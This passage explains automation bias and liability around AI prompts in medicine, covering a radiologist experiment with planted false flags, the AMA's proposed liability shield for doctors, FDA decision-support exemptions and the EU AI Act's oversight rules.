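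Without AI, the radiologists asked for a CT in 51.4% of readings of those eight X-rays. With the false flags, they did so in 80.5% when they believed the AI's result would be deleted and 86.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. So most of the increase came from the wrong advice, and expecting the result to stay on file added 5.5 points. The analysis covered only five radiologists, or 40 readings per session, so 5.5 points is about two readings. But the radiologists also knew that nobody could sue them, and the effect of keeping the result on file might be larger when somebody can.

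Baird describes the incentive as "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and everyone shares the cost. Suppose a doctor receives prompts about 100 patients and thinks, correctly, that only one has a weak heart. Scanning them all at $1,801 each would cost about $180,000. The doctor would pay none of it, but she could be sued if she missed that one patient.

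*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) connects the jury studies to this kind of defensive testing and to doctors' demands for legal protection. Bernstein told Bettelheim that the concern is that clinicians will overcorrect by ordering follow-up scans and exams.

### The hospital's threshold and the developer's contract

A clinician controls only part of what happens with a prompt. In the example clinic with 20 affected patients, raising the tool's specificity from 89.1% to 98% makes it miss about six more of them. If one of those additional patients comes to harm, the person who chose that setting is more responsible than a doctor who never received a prompt. A hospital also decides who gets each prompt and how many tools can interrupt the same doctor.

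In October 2026, the AMA proposed a nonbinding framework for AI that performs clinical functions, which includes a principle that would suit such cases. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the AMA would base accountability on each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. For a prompt, the developer usually knows most about the algorithm's errors, the hospital controls the settings, and the clinician knows the patient.

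*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Johns Hopkins researchers who noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Contracts can also place responsibility on doctors. Bettelheim reports that in a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Some contracts also contain indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's losses from a lawsuit.

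An injured patient might also claim against the developer under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. But courts in England and Wales have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, according to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). Medical Protection, which defends doctors, fears that they will become a "liability sink", the easiest target for a claim whether they follow bad advice or reject good advice. The Law Commission plans to review the law.

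California has moved some responsibility to hospitals. In 2026 it enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when using AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. A hospital that disciplined doctors for declining prompts could have trouble meeting that requirement.

### The AMA's proposed shield

On 9 November 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates voted to seek federal and state laws that would protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The policy also covers doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Liability for a defective product would fall on its manufacturer, vendor or distributor. Hospitals, insurers and others that require the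 use of a particular product would be liable for its harmful errors. AI companies would also have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest when a hospital requires the tool and the doctor can't check the data behind its recommendations. The AMA gives the example of a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The mock-jury results also support protecting doctors who decline the AI's advice, since participants judged the same missed bleed more harshly when AI had flagged it.

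On the other hand, negligence law in principle already protects a doctor who declined a prompt for a good reason. A liability shield would make the most difference for doctors who declined without one, or who accepted advice that any competent colleague would have questioned. The doctor is often the only person who can notice that the advice doesn't fit the patient, and a broad shield would weaken her incentive to check. If juries misjudge reasonable refusals, courts could address that more narrowly by letting jurors hear the tool's error rate.

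If a legislature protected doctors but left contracts like the one in Alabama in force, an injured patient might also lose the claim against the doctor without gaining one against the developer. The AMA tries to avoid this by proposing to move liability to vendors, so the result for patients largely depends on whether legislators adopt both the protection for doctors and the liability for vendors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's October framework also targets indemnification clauses.

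Even then, the parties would argue about who was at fault for an error. If the tool worked as designed, but the hospital set a high threshold and the doctor dismissed a prompt in a hurry, it is unclear whether the product was defective. Phillips reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, sees an advantage in negligence law here, because courts can ask in each case who owed a duty, what standard applied and what caused the harm.

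### When is decision support a medical device?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
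2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The ECG tool in EAGLE fails the first condition because it analyses a signal. Changing its message from "low ejection fraction" to "consider an echocardiogram" wouldn't exempt it. SepsisLab would probably be a device too, because it forecasts sepsis over the next four hours. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that software can be exempt if it predicts long-term cardiovascular risk from established data, but not if it predicts imminent events.

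The wording matters more for software that works from the written record, such as a language model that reads a doctor's notes. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the third condition as covering lists of options but not a single specific recommendation, partly because of concern about automation bias. Software could therefore be exempt if it suggested three possible tests, but would be a device if it suggested only one.

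The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. It now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it won't enforce the device rules, when software meets the other conditions and gives a single recommendation because only one option is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law. The agency still considers such software a device, and a later administration could start enforcing the rules without asking Congress.

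*FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". For a breathless patient, a doctor could reasonably start with an echocardiogram, a chest X-ray or a blood test, so a message that suggests only one of them may not qualify. A cautious developer would offer a list. It's doubtful that this makes patients safer, because participants in the eardrum experiment often copied the top answer from a ranked list.

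The fourth condition of the exemption could also affect lawsuits, because it requires a developer to intend that clinicians will not rely primarily on its software. If a patient sues, the developer could cite that intention as evidence that the decision belonged to the clinician. But the exemption determines only whether the FDA regulates the software, so a court would still have to decide who was negligent.

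### Automation bias in EU law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, and override or disregard that output. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, defined as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits prompts well.

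Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to build in features for human oversight, and Article 26 requires the hospital to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires evidence that clinicians catch the software's errors. A warning about automation bias might help a developer comply, but physicians in a study in Pakistan still followed planted errors after a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Article 14 also requires that clinicians be able to override a prompt, but it doesn't protect them from a negligence claim if they were wrong to do so.

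AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of the high-risk rules for these products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses now apply from 2 December 2027.
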